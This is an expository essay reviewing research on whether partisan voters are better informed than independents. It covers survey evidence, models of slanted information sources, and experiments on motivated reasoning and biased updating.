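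| Attachment to a party | All constituencies | Labour–Conservative contests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not very strong | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Fairly strong | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Very strong | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Very strong, and "always" votes that way | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The estimate of 0.09 is too small to distinguish from zero. The largest advantage in the full sample, 0.57, is about a third of a standard deviation and about 40% of the advantage that university graduates had over the least educated group. When Larcinese also controlled for income, which many people declined to report, the four estimates for the full sample fell slightly, to 0.08, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.36.

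These results are good evidence that committed partisans knew more than people with no party, but weak evidence that the most committed had stopped learning. The drop from 0.57 to 0.40 is no larger than the ordinary statistical uncertainty in either number. Larcinese showed that the partisan groups' scores were not all equal, but the difference between weak and strong supporters could explain that. The top group also did not necessarily support its party more strongly than the group below it. Both groups called themselves very strong supporters, but only the top group gave habit as the main reason for their vote.

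Larcinese found a clearer fall when he sorted people by their place on a left-right scale. Those two steps from the centre scored 0.56 above people at the exact centre, while those at the far ends scored only 0.09 above. But an extreme position on this scale is a poor guide to party loyalty, since the two had a correlation of only 0.28. Larcinese also cites Thomas Palfrey and Keith Poole's study of the 1980 American presidential election, which found that more extreme voters were better informed and that voters indifferent between the candidates were less informed.

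The survey also doesn't show that attachment to a party causes learning, and Larcinese doesn't claim it does. People who follow politics for other reasons may come to prefer a party because of what they learn.

### When the candidates look alike

A small quality gap weakens the motive to search, even though a close comparison takes more evidence. In the formula, this works through τ, the amount by which a voter expects evidence to move her. Let v be the typical size of the gap she thinks possible before she looks, and σ the noise in the evidence. If she gives noisy evidence no more weight than it deserves, then:

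τ = v²/√(v² + σ²)

With σ = 4, τ is 0.24 if she thinks the gap is typically about 1, and 0.06 if she thinks it is about 0.5. Halving the gap she expects cuts an undecided voter's reason to search to about a quarter, because she would lose half as much from a wrong choice and is also less likely to learn from the same evidence which candidate is better.

Candidates can be close in the polls without being close in quality. A tight race increases the chance that one vote will decide it, so every voter has more at stake. It also brings more information to people who weren't looking for any. Larcinese expected voters in the 100 seats that the BBC named as the battleground of the 1997 election to see more coverage and campaigning than voters elsewhere. When two candidates are nearly equal in quality but the seat is safe, voters have neither of these reasons to learn.

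Voters act on the gap they perceive between the candidates, and partisans may perceive a much larger one than independents do. Suppose an independent thinks the candidates are so alike that evidence would move her by only 0.1. With s = 1, looking at the evidence is worth 0.04 to her. It is worth 0.083, about twice as much, to a partisan who has a lean of 1 and expects evidence to move her by 1, even though she already has a favourite. If the partisan exaggerates every difference threefold, both her lean and the amount by which evidence might move her triple, and looking becomes three times as valuable to her, just as it would if her stakes had tripled.

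But exaggeration can also make her stop searching. If it only makes her surer of her own side, raising her lean from 1 to 2 while τ stays at 1, the value drops to 0.008, a fifth of the independent's. A partisan who wants to choose correctly keeps searching only if she believes both that the choice matters a great deal and that she might be choosing wrongly. The evidence she finds reduces her noise just as much even if she was wrong about how much the candidates differ.

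Americans' views of the 2026 congressional elections fit the first half of this account. Pew Research Center's *Unconventional Right and Tuned-Out Middle are less engaged with the midterm elections* measures engagement by whether registered voters say it "really matters" which party wins Congress and how much thought they have given to the elections. The two groups in the title were less engaged than the others. They may pay little attention because they don't think the outcome matters much, but they may also think that because they haven't paid enough attention to see a difference between the parties.

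### What knowledge quizzes measure

What People Know's *Are Swing Voters Stupid?* (2012), a blog post based on a national survey, found that partisans knew more than independents, as they had in the 2000 election study. But strong Democrats and strong Republicans did about equally well, so the Republicans' lead in 2000 may not be lasting. Republican leaners had an edge over Democratic leaners, which the post attributes mostly to education.

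Pew Research Center's *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* gives newer figures, from September 2025, for people grouped by their engagement in public life. It reports how 5,195 adults answered four questions: which party controlled the Senate, which controlled the House, what office their governor held, and what a tax on imports is called. Among Mobilizers, the group most active in politics, 68% answered all four correctly, compared with 41% of Outsiders, who take little part in anything. But political activity is evidently not the only source of this knowledge, since 72% of Connectors, who join groups and give money but take much less part in politics, also answered all four correctly.

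Education matters at least as much. Only 41% of Mobilizers with no more than a high school education answered every question correctly, compared with 57% of Outsiders with a college degree. Pew found that greater engagement was still associated with greater knowledge after accounting for education, age and political involvement. But a simple comparison of partisans and independents may partly reflect who went to college.

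The less engaged tended to be unsure rather than wrong. Half of Outsiders answered "not sure" at least once, compared with 15% of Mobilizers. No more than 10% of any group chose a wrong answer to any question. In terms of the earlier model, the less engaged had more noise but showed no sign of more bias. Some of the gap may reflect differences in willingness to guess, since Pew notes that men guess more often than women on such questions.

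Quizzes of this kind are often very short. The ANES online guide to public opinion groups respondents by knowledge using one question, which party held the House majority before the election. When YouGov asked Americans in 2024 which party controlled the House, 61% chose correctly, 19% chose the wrong party and 20% were unsure. If everyone who chose the wrong party was guessing, about as many others would have guessed right, and only about 42% would have known the answer.

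A larger difficulty is that knowing who controls the House hardly helps a voter judge which of two candidates would govern better. Larcinese defends such questions by citing Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who examined nearly 3,700 survey questions and concluded that a general knowledge scale works about as well whatever mix of topics it covers. That supports using a quiz to find people who know a lot about politics in general. But a partisan who knows a lot in general may still have read little about her own candidate's failings, and a quiz about institutions would not reveal that.

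Quizzes may also underrate independents. The What People Know post suggests that people who do badly on them may still sense which candidate would serve their interests, even if they couldn't explain why to a political scientist's satisfaction. This is the writer's hunch, and testing it would require measuring how often such people vote correctly, which quizzes don't do.

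## What slanted sources can teach a voter

Much of a partisan's extra knowledge comes from commentators, outlets and friends on her own side. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that someone who wants only to decide well can sometimes do better with advice from a person who shares her lean than with neutral advice, even if neutral advice is just as easy to get and she takes no pleasure in agreement.

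### Why a friendly critic can change a vote

Suppose a voter is justifiably 80% sure that candidate A is better than candidate B. A neutral columnist endorses the better candidate 75% of the time. If he endorses A, she votes for A, as she would have anyway. If he endorses B, his endorsement favours B by 3 to 1, but she started at 4 to 1 for A, so the combined odds still favour A by 4 to 3. His endorsement can't change her vote, so her accuracy stays at 80%.

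Now suppose she reads a columnist who favours A. He endorses A 95% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better, so an endorsement of A tells her little. But he endorses B only 5% of the time when A is better, compared with 40% when B is. His rare endorsement of B is therefore evidence of 8 to 1 in B's favour. That outweighs her 4 to 1 for A, leaving B ahead by 2 to 1, and she switches. Her accuracy rises to 84%:

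0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84

In signal detection terms, the friendly columnist and the neutral one are about equally good at telling the candidates apart, but the friendly one needs much stronger evidence before he will endorse B. His verdicts are more useful to the voter because she also needs much stronger evidence before she will support B.

The table shows how often voters with different leans choose correctly if they make the best use of one columnist. The pro-B columnist favours B exactly as much as the pro-A columnist favours A.

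| Chance that A is better | No columnist | Neutral | Pro-A | Pro-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 73% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The neutral columnist is the best choice for a voter who is less than about 64% sure of A. The pro-A columnist is best from there up to about 89%, and beyond that none of the three can change her vote. The pro-B columnist is useless to a voter who is 80% sure of A, because she expects him to attack A whatever the truth is. A partisan who reads only her own side may therefore do so because it is more useful to her, rather than to avoid bad news. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a leader learns more about a plan's dangers from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral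 adviser.

This assumes that the voter's lean matches the real odds, which are often nearer to even in a close contest. If the odds are even but she still feels 80% sure of A, she will be right 67.5% of the time with the pro-A columnist and only 50% of the time with the neutral one, whom she ignores. The pro-A columnist therefore offsets much of her bias. But an independent with no lean who reads the neutral columnist is right 75% of the time. In this example, the partisan does better only if the independent reads no columnist, which may be true of many independents.

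The columnist must also be willing to endorse the other side. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) concludes that when a policymaker is biased enough, others provide information with the same bias. If commentators respond to voters in the same way, a very partisan audience will get columnists who never endorse the other side and therefore teach it nothing about which candidate is better.

### Whether readers allow for slant

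A voter also has to know which way a source leans. If she mistakes the pro-A columnist for a neutral one, she will treat his endorsement of B as only 3-to-1 evidence for B and stay with A, losing the whole gain. When he endorses A, her confidence will rise from 80% to 92%, when it should rise only to 86%.

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested whether real readers make this allowance. Using surveys of 32,014 people from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns, they compared the voting plans of readers interviewed before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. They estimated each paper's slant from its owner and its readers' preferences. By this measure, the New York Times had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000 and the Dallas Morning News had a 17% chance.

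Predictable endorsements, such as the New York Times's of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News's of George W. Bush, each won over less than 1% of readers. Surprising endorsements, of Gore by the Denver Post and of Bush by the Chicago Sun-Times, won over about 3%. When Knight and Chiang separated the effect of surprise from the effect of the endorsement itself, only surprise mattered, as we would expect if readers fully allowed for slant.

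This is good support for Calvert's idea, although the estimates are imprecise. The effect was clear in 2004 but not in 2000 alone, and it weakened when Knight and Chiang allowed each paper's readers to follow their own trend. It was also much stronger among moderates than in the whole sample, so it provides the least evidence about committed partisans. Moderates may simply have been closer to switching.

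Readers can easily allow for the slant in an endorsement because it is openly an opinion, but slant in ordinary news is harder to spot. Knight and Chiang cite a study of Fox News's arrival in American towns that estimated the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. If viewers had fully discounted its slant, it should not have moved them so consistently in one direction. In another theory Knight and Chiang describe, people who cannot check a report judge its quality partly by whether it fits what they already believe, so a partisan may sincerely mistake a friendly outlet for an accurate one.

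### What opposed sides bring to light

Adding the other side's verdict to her own side's helps the voter only slightly. If she is 80% sure of A and the two slanted columnists' errors are independent, reading both instead of only her own side's raises her accuracy from 84% to 85.2%. But columnists also report facts, and the facts she gets from the other side can help her much more than its verdict.

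Slanted sources can inform a voter partly because rivals may search harder than a neutral investigator. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied what happens when investigators' rewards depend on the decision that follows. Suppose both candidates have done something disgraceful, and anyone who investigates either one has an even chance of discovering it. A single investigator is rewarded only if his findings tip the choice toward one candidate. Once he has found A's misdeed, he has good reason to stop, because finding B's as well would make the candidates even again and lose him the reward. Two rivals, one rewarded for exposing A and the other for exposing B, will both keep looking. A quarter of the time they find both misdeeds, whereas the single investigator would have reported only one and made an even contest look one-sided.

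The theory doesn't transfer perfectly to news. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker promise payments that depend on the outcome. Voters cannot pay journalists that way. But journalists who want their party to win have a motive to search even without such payment. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the theory to payment for the information itself, finds that partisan investigators cost less to hire than impartial ones. The danger is that each rival will keep quiet about whatever hurts his own side. A voter who hears only one of them may be worse off than if she had relied on the lazy neutral investigator.

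A voter can correct for what slanted sources omit by reading sources with opposing slants. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, illustrate this with two imaginary reports on a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate and quotes a gloomy economist but omits the old rate. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", says the rate rose by just 0.2 points and quotes a cheerful strategist but omits the rate itself. Neither report contains anything false. Someone who reads both can work out that unemployment rose from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, and knows that respectable experts disagree about what the rise means.

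In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs, and newspapers omit facts to please them. If beliefs are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, two competing papers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, further out than any of their readers, because papers that differ more can charge higher prices. Competition therefore gives the average reader more slanted news than a monopoly would. But it helps a "conscientious reader," who reads both papers and so recovers everything that either left out. Mullainathan and Shleifer think coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky worked this way. The left-wing press collected information that excused him, the right-wing press collected information that incriminated him, and much of the truth came out.

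Cross-checking fails when both newspapers slant the same way, since the reader then learns no more than she would from the less slanted one alone. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on subjects where most of the public shares a prejudice, such as dislike of a foreign country. Their model also implies that conscientious readers are rare, because the taste for agreement that leads the two papers to slant in opposite directions also gives most people a reason to buy only one.

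*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) reaches an even more hopeful finding. When persuaders have directly opposed interests and there are only two possibilities, such as A or B being better, the audience always learns the truth, provided that the persuaders care at all what it believes. Either persuader could reveal everything, and since one's gain is the other's loss, neither can count on gaining from the audience's doubt. But the finding assumes that persuaders choose only which tests to run and cannot hide the results, and that the audience sees all of them. Political campaigns hide bad results, and many voters see only one side's.

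Opposed sources are also useful because their errors are more likely to differ. Suppose a partisan follows equally noisy outlets, and the correlation between any two outlets' errors is 0.5 because they rely on the same reporters and repeat one another. Averaging ten of them leaves slightly more noise than averaging two such outlets with unrelated errors. If she has already read nine, a tenth reduces her noise by only about half a percent. This helps explain the complaint that political fans learn little from more of the same. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, describe a similar trade-off for a leader choosing between an adviser who shares her views but has information that overlaps with hers, and a more biased adviser who knows different things.

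The mix of outlets she reads matters too. If she reads three friendly outlets for every hostile one and takes a simple average, she ends up with half the slant she would get from friendly outlets alone, assuming the two kinds slant equally far in opposite directions. If she knew how far each outlet slanted, she could subtract the slant, but she still couldn't fill in the particular facts that her own side had left out.

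### Can one party's media beat neutral media?

These arguments treat the two sides as equally reliable. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *In defense of partisanship*, argues that one side may be more reliable than the other, and that one party's media can be more reliable than neutral media. He doesn't claim that partisan outlets are usually better. If one party's outlets are unusually good, he expects the other's to be very bad.

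His explanation starts with how partisan outlets treat experts and authorities, defending those whose statements help their party and attacking those whose statements hurt it. Over the years, the two sides come to rely on very different people. In the United States, Democratic outlets respect climate scientists, whose findings threaten the profits of oil companies allied with the Republicans. Republican outlets respect conservative Christian leaders, whom Democratic outlets mock. If climate scientists are reliable, Democratic media will be right about the climate and Republican media will be repeatedly wrong. If Christian leaders have special insight, Republicans have an excellent guide that Democrats ignore.

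Sinhababu thinks neutral outlets have their own bias. They want an audience from both parties, and advertisers pay more to reach wealthy people, so managers avoid offending popular opinion or the rich. The media of a party that opposes a popular belief may report facts that discredit it more plainly. He thinks the Democrats have the better media because their coalition is too diverse for any one group's peculiar beliefs to dominate it, whereas white evangelicals and the wealthy dominate the Republican coalition.

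His main evidence is the debate before the 2003 invasion over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Judith Miller of the New York Times passed on false stories from supposed Iraqi defectors. Mainstream commentators and cartoonists ridiculed Hans Blix, the United Nations inspector who was not finding the weapons, and Republican outlets supported President Bush. The doubters were mostly on Democratic blogs such as Daily Kos. Its founder, Markos Moulitsas, asked in December 2002 why the government didn't give the inspectors the name of one suspected site. He later pointed out that an Iraqi drone, which Secretary of State Colin Powell had described as a threat to America, was made of balsa wood and duct tape and could fly no more than five miles.

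Sinhababu chose this case because the question was simple, important and long debated, and now has a definite answer. He admits that no single example could prove his point, but he also chose this one knowing who had turned out to be right. Democratic bloggers had a motive to doubt a Republican president whatever the evidence, so readers should have expected their doubts. By Calvert's reasoning, doubts on Fox News would have been far more informative. The same distrust of Bush could also mislead people, as it presumably misled the Democrats who told pollsters in 2007 that he had known of the September 11 attacks in advance.

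A survey that Mullainathan and Shleifer mention supports half of his claim. It found that people who got their news from Fox were less informed about Iraqi weapons, and about whether Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks, than the audiences of the public broadcasters PBS and NPR. One party's media may therefore be worse than neutral media, but the survey doesn't show that the other party's media were better.

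A deeper difficulty is that voters have no neutral way to tell which party's media to trust. Sinhababu thinks the answer depends on whether the distinctive beliefs of evangelicals and the wealthy tend to be true, but a voter who could settle that would have little need for partisan media. He expects Republicans to dismiss his essay as more Democratic media, and replies that they would need a rival account of the two coalitions. They could easily produce one by arguing, for example, that the academics and unions on the Democratic side also have self-serving beliefs.

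Even if he is right about the Democrats, that doesn't make partisans in general better informed. Suppose one party's media are right 85% of the time, neutral media 70% and the other party's media 45%. If partisans are evenly divided and each believes her own party's media, they will be right 65% of the time on average, less often than people who follow neutral media.

Sinhababu also limits his argument to questions of public policy. He sees no obvious reason why one party's politicians should be more prone to scandal or its media fairer about scandals, so he expects neutral outlets to be more reliable on that subject. His argument could help a voter decide which candidate has the better policies, but not which is more honest.

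### Deferring to fellow partisans

A voter who switches candidates when a columnist who usually backs her party opposes its candidate is using his opinion as evidence. Many partisans instead adopt their side's opinions without weighing them, which philosophers call deference. Its defenders argue that people in the same party share values, so a voter who defers to a better-informed fellow partisan ends up roughly where her own research would have led her. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, accepts that this could work in principle but denies that it usually does.

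Her first objection is that shared values often result from party loyalty. She cites the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, who studied people whose party and position on an issue no longer matched. They changed their position to match their party in 53% of cases and changed party in only 28%. If voters took their values from their party, sharing those values is no evidence that the party has good judgement.

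Woodard also argues that deference out of loyalty is irrational even when it leads to true beliefs. She compares people who defer this way to a man who believes everything his parents say because he wants them to love him, and whose parents happen to always be right. This is a fair criticism of his reasoning, but his beliefs are still true. In comparing partisans with independents, it matters more whether deference tends to lead people to the better candidate.

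Here she relies on experiments. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk found that less sophisticated voters who relied on party cues were less likely to choose the candidate they would have wanted with full information. Such cues generally helped sophisticated voters, but when the other party's candidate did not fit that party's usual image, these voters' chance of choosing correctly fell from 77% to 58%. In another study, Howard Lavine and colleagues found that committed partisans, unlike those with mixed feelings about their party, often chose a policy because their party endorsed it, even when an alternative was clearly closer to their own stated values.

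Another of Woodard's objections starts from the clustering of unrelated opinions, which Lindsey also noticed. A partisan who accepts her party's whole list must believe that her opponents are wrong on many unrelated questions. Woodard argues that this needs an explanation and that no plausible one is available. Sinhababu tries to give one with an account of the coalitions, but each party can explain the other's errors in this way, so having such an explanation gives a partisan little reassurance.

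Trust in fellow partisans can extend to subjects where party is irrelevant. In an experiment that Woodard describes, people had to sort unfamiliar shapes and could see how well others had done. They still preferred advice from those who shared their politics to advice from more accurate people who didn't. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) suggests more charitably that participants may have thought their political opponents more likely to deceive them on a trivial task. The article argues more generally that people who want the truth have reason to trust those who share their values, and that an observer may be unable to tell this trust from loyalty. It concedes that fear of deception is a weaker reason to ignore politicians' public statements, because a politician who lies in public also misleads his own supporters.

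### Whether partisans listen to the other side

Partisans tend to choose news that suits them. Knight and Chiang note that in Washington, left-leaning readers pick the Washington Post and right-leaning readers pick the Washington Times. Experimenters can show people information from the other side that they would not have looked for, and see whether they use it.

In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) studied how 3,206 Democrats and Republicans responded to advice from supporters of either party. Participants rated how likely ten non-political headlines were to be true, saw a rating from a supporter of one party or the other, and then rated the headline again. The advice always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so ignoring it made people less accurate. When only a cent was at stake, Democrats moved about 69% less toward the advice if it came from a Republican.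 Republicans treated both kinds of adviser alike. Raising the stakes to as much as $10 did not help.

Information about the advisers had more effect on what people believed. After learning that the other party's supporters had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, participants became about 19 percentage points more confident that those supporters were the better judges. Equally strong evidence in favour of their own party's supporters raised their confidence in them by about 12 points. Partisans may therefore be willing to learn whom to trust, at least when the subject isn't political and they have a clear record of past performance. Voters rarely get such a record for political commentators.

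In the week before the 2020 presidential election, Molleman, Gradassi and colleagues (2021, *Partisan biases in social information use*) paid 116 Democrats and 105 Republicans to forecast each party's share of the vote in 20 states. After each forecast, participants saw one by another Democrat or Republican, usually 15 to 18 points away from their own, and could revise theirs. On average they moved 29% of the way toward it, or about five points. They moved further when the forecast came from their own side and when it was good news for their party.

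The preference for their own side's forecasters was small, however. Among Republicans, who accounted for most of it, the difference was about 3% of the distance between the two forecasts, or roughly half a point of vote share. Among Democrats it was too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang and Rand found the reverse, so the two experiments together give little reason to think that either party is generally worse at taking advice. In both, the larger problem for many participants was giving too little weight to anyone else's opinion. Neither experiment included independents, who may discount other people's opinions just as much.

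A single forecast or rating also exposes a voter to much less from the other side than regularly following its news does. Zhang and Rand cite a field experiment in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. Switching channels substantially changed the viewers' factual beliefs and political attitudes. They could evidently learn from a channel they normally avoided, but they had to be paid to watch it.

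## How partisans distort what they learn

A partisan who reads a great deal, including some of what the other side publishes, may still misjudge the candidates if she interprets what she reads in her party's favour. The harm depends on whether her bias affects only her starting opinion or also how she reads the news. Suppose two candidates are equally good, but she starts out thinking her own is 2 points better and gives that opinion as much weight as four news items. If she then reads fairly, more reading corrects her prejudice, cutting her error to about 1 point after four items and about 0.2 after 36. But if she also reads every item as 0.5 points more favourable to her party than it is, her error stays above 0.5 however much she reads, because the average of the items is skewed by the same amount.

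Researchers have looked for distortion in what people choose to read, how they respond to it, what they remember and how they answer surveys.

### Choosing what to read

In *Hot Cognition or Cool Consideration?* (2002), Redlawsk followed 99 people from New Jersey through a simulated presidential primary with six candidates, divided between the two parties. For about 20 minutes, a computer showed a changing list of headings, such as a candidate's position on term limits, and participants clicked on whatever they wanted to read. They could read about all six candidates but vote only in their own party's primary. The candidates were invented, so any favouritism had to develop during the campaign.

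If participants had clicked at random, each candidate would have received about 17% of their attention. Instead, candidates they liked received 21% each, candidates they disliked received 12% each, and the candidate they eventually voted for received 25%. Redlawsk had warned a random subset of participants that they would have to list everything they remembered and justify their vote, but this group searched just as unevenly as the others.

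Some of this unevenness is sensible. Participants had little reason to study candidates they couldn't vote for, and in a crowded race, dropping the least promising ones early saves time. Redlawsk also measured liking after the campaign, so people may have come to like the candidates they happened to read about most. A voter with only two candidates to compare has less excuse for neglecting one of them.

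### Arguing with bad news

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on how people respond to unwelcome evidence. They asked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty to rate the quality of research on whether it deters murder. They had invented the research, and they varied its results while keeping its methods the same. Both groups thought the research was better when they liked its results.

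Redlawsk saw signs of something similar in his campaign. Participants who had not been warned that they would have to justify their vote spent about 1.9 seconds longer on an item they disliked about their chosen candidate than on one they liked. He also asked two-thirds of participants partway through whom they preferred, and for items they read about that candidate afterwards, the difference was 3.1 seconds. He suspects that they used the time to argue against the bad news or remind themselves of the candidate's strengths. Participants who had been warned did not slow down in this way.

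The bad news may even have increased support. Among participants Redlawsk hadn't warned, the 13 who read something they disliked about the candidate they had named rated that candidate 86 out of 100 on average, compared with 77 for the 20 who read nothing they disliked. Among those he had warned, the averages were 69 for the seven who read something they disliked and 78 for the other 22. These groups are tiny, and Redlawsk didn't decide at random who would see bad news. Enthusiasts read more about their candidate, so they are more likely to come across something they dislike.

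Redlawsk then gave participants full information about the candidate they had chosen and the closest rival, and about 75% said they would vote the same way again. Unwarned participants who wanted to change their vote had disliked 14% of what they read about their candidate, compared with 6% for those who were content. He concluded that resisting bad news had led people to vote badly. But a badly chosen candidate also gives supporters more to dislike, so the poor choice may have come first. The warned participants are better evidence for his view, since they tended to vote better when they encountered more bad news.

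His participants were defending candidates they had known for only a few minutes, against rivals from the same party. An independent who takes an early liking to one candidate could make the same mistake. Some participants did change their minds, and 18 of the 64 he had interrupted voted for someone else.

### Remembering

People who accept unwelcome evidence might still forget it sooner than evidence they liked. Kim tested this in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025), using messages about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. In 2016, about 1,500 Americans read either a placebo text or four pieces of evidence that the law was speeding up, or slowing down, the growth of health costs. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward whatever evidence they read. On average, the messages narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes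 to the law by about 4 percentage points.

Kim questioned participants again about 80 and 160 days later. By then most of the effect had gone, and partisans had forgotten evidence that suited their party as readily as evidence that didn't. With so little of the effect left, a difference in how fast it faded would have been hard to detect. But Kim also found no difference after only ten days in a separate experiment about the economy.

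The political scientist Larry Bartels had reported a different pattern in 2014. An Obama advertisement at first made supporters of both Obama and his opponent Mitt Romney more likely to say they would vote for Obama, but the effect wore off only among Romney's supporters. Biased forgetting may therefore happen in some campaigns, though the evidence for it is weaker than for biased reading.

### Telling a survey

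People's survey answers can also differ from their beliefs. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, recruited 1,253 Americans for an experiment with nine factual questions on subjects such as Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. One group saw questions written as commercial pollsters often write them, with no "don't know" option and with remarks about what some people believe. Members of this group were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. For another group, the researchers added a "don't know" option, discouraged guessing and removed the remarks, and the gap was 21 points. It was about 10 points when they counted only correct answers given with complete confidence.

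Researchers disagree about what inflates the gaps. Markus Prior and colleagues, including Sood, concluded in 2015 that people who know an unwelcome fact give the wrong answer to cheer for their side. John Bullock and colleagues concluded in the same year that people who don't know the answer guess in their party's favour. In both teams' experiments, paying people for correct answers made their answers less partisan. Shen and colleagues now agree with Bullock's team.

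The difference between cheering and guessing matters for voting, because someone who is merely cheering knows the truth and can use it when she votes. Someone who assumes that unemployment must have risen under the other party's president may well vote on that assumption, even if she would have chosen "don't know" on a better survey. A small reminder can prompt such guesses. A 2012 survey asked whether unemployment had fallen since the 2010 elections. Some people read that Republicans had regained control of Congress in those elections, while others read that Democrats had kept the Senate. The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers was about 4 points with the reminder about Republicans and 20 points with the one about Democrats.

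Strict scoring can also hide real differences between the parties. In another of their surveys, Shen and colleagues gave credit only to people who were completely sure that the right answer was correct and that every other answer was wrong. Hardly anyone met this standard on most of the questions, so the parties' scores could not differ much. Removing guesses reduces partisans' apparent bias, but it also lowers the number of correct answers, so partisans know less than ordinary polls suggest.

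### How large is the bias?

Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments similar to the death penalty study, with 18,815 participants. The average correlation between whether information suited people and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between judgements of welcome and unwelcome information. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255.

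The results ranged from no bias to a correlation of 0.70. Unpublished experiments averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for published ones, so the true average may be somewhat lower than 0.245. Ditto and colleagues left out moderates and independents because information can suit or challenge only someone who has a side, so their result shows how biased partisans are but not how much more biased they are than independents.

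People can also favour their own side's evidence without any motive to do so, since it is reasonable to doubt a claim that contradicts what one already knows. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. He asked Americans factual questions on nine political topics, such as the murder rate at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Thaler then showed them a message saying the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $10.

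Because participants had just said that the answer was equally likely to be higher or lower, neither message gave them any evidence of whether its source was truthful. Yet they thought a message that suited their party was about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. They also trusted the lying source more than the truthful one, by 6 points. Their guesses tended to err in the direction they preferred, and the lying source's messages encouraged them to go further that way. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, they did not trust the lying source more.

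The bias grew with party attachment. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who barely prefers one party and about 14 points for someone who rates her own party at 100 and the other at zero.

A gap of 9 points is a small distortion. It is roughly what we would expect if partisans judged each message as if they had extra evidence of 1.2 to 1 that it was true when it was welcome, and that it was false when it was unwelcome. Strong evidence, such as a friendly columnist's surprise endorsement of the opponent, would easily overcome this. But most news about two nearly equal candidates is weak evidence. Suppose the opponent is slightly better and each item is evidence of only 1.1 to 1 in his favour. A partisan who shifts every item by 1.2 to 1 toward her own party will conclude that her candidate is better, and will grow more confident as she reads more. Thaler didn't test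 judgements of candidates, so this is only an illustration.

Other researchers have found a larger bias. In 2020, Michael Schwalbe, Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues at Stanford showed supporters and opponents of Donald Trump true and invented headlines, including an invented one about him beating a chess grandmaster. According to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, people's belief in a headline depended more on whether it suited their politics than on whether it was true. But in the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, truth had about four times the effect of politics.

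Cohen attributes such differences to method. His team invented its false headlines, hid the headlines' sources and told participants that the study was about memory and communication. Earlier researchers had often used existing headlines, named the source and told participants what the study was testing. People are probably more careful when they know their judgement is being tested, as Redlawsk's warned participants seem to have been. The Stanford experiment may therefore be closer to ordinary reading.

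Schwalbe and colleagues also found more bias in responses to true headlines than to false ones, as people were more inclined to reject true headlines they disliked than to believe false ones they liked. This especially harms partisans who rely on friendly sources, because a rare unwelcome report from their own side is the news most likely to correct their vote.

### How hostility changes the response

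The partisans in Kim's 2016 experiment accepted unwelcome evidence about health costs, which suggests that partisans don't always resist such evidence. Kim suspected that they accepted it because the setting was calm, and ran another experiment in 2018 with 4,506 participants. Some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. They then read evidence about health costs, either in polite language or with insults aimed at one side, such as a remark that Republicans in Washington were "idiotic".

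Among people who had criticised their own party and then read a polite message, welcome evidence moved attitudes to the law by 4 percentage points and unwelcome evidence moved them by 6. In the more hostile conditions, welcome evidence moved attitudes by 7 points and unwelcome evidence by only 3. The average response was about 5 points in both settings, so hostility didn't stop partisans from learning, but it made them respond more to evidence that favoured their own side. Democrats and Republicans who read the same evidence in a hostile setting ended up about 5 points further apart than if they had read none.

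Kim compared these changes with a simulation of people who update their opinions without bias. Partisans in the calm setting behaved almost exactly like the simulated people, while those in the hostile settings did not. Real campaigns include plenty of insults, and passionate partisans already dislike the other side, so the hostile settings are probably the better guide to how they judge candidates. Pure independents skipped the writing task, so the comparison doesn't show how much hostility would affect them.

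### When resisting evidence is reasonable

People can resist evidence without being biased. Lord and colleagues gave the example of a cancer specialist who dismisses a report of a herbal cure because of what she knows about cancer. People may also reject an argument because it rests on values they don't share. A supporter of gun control, for instance, may be unmoved by the argument that handgun accidents kill few young children, because she thinks even a few deaths matter more than the right to own a gun.

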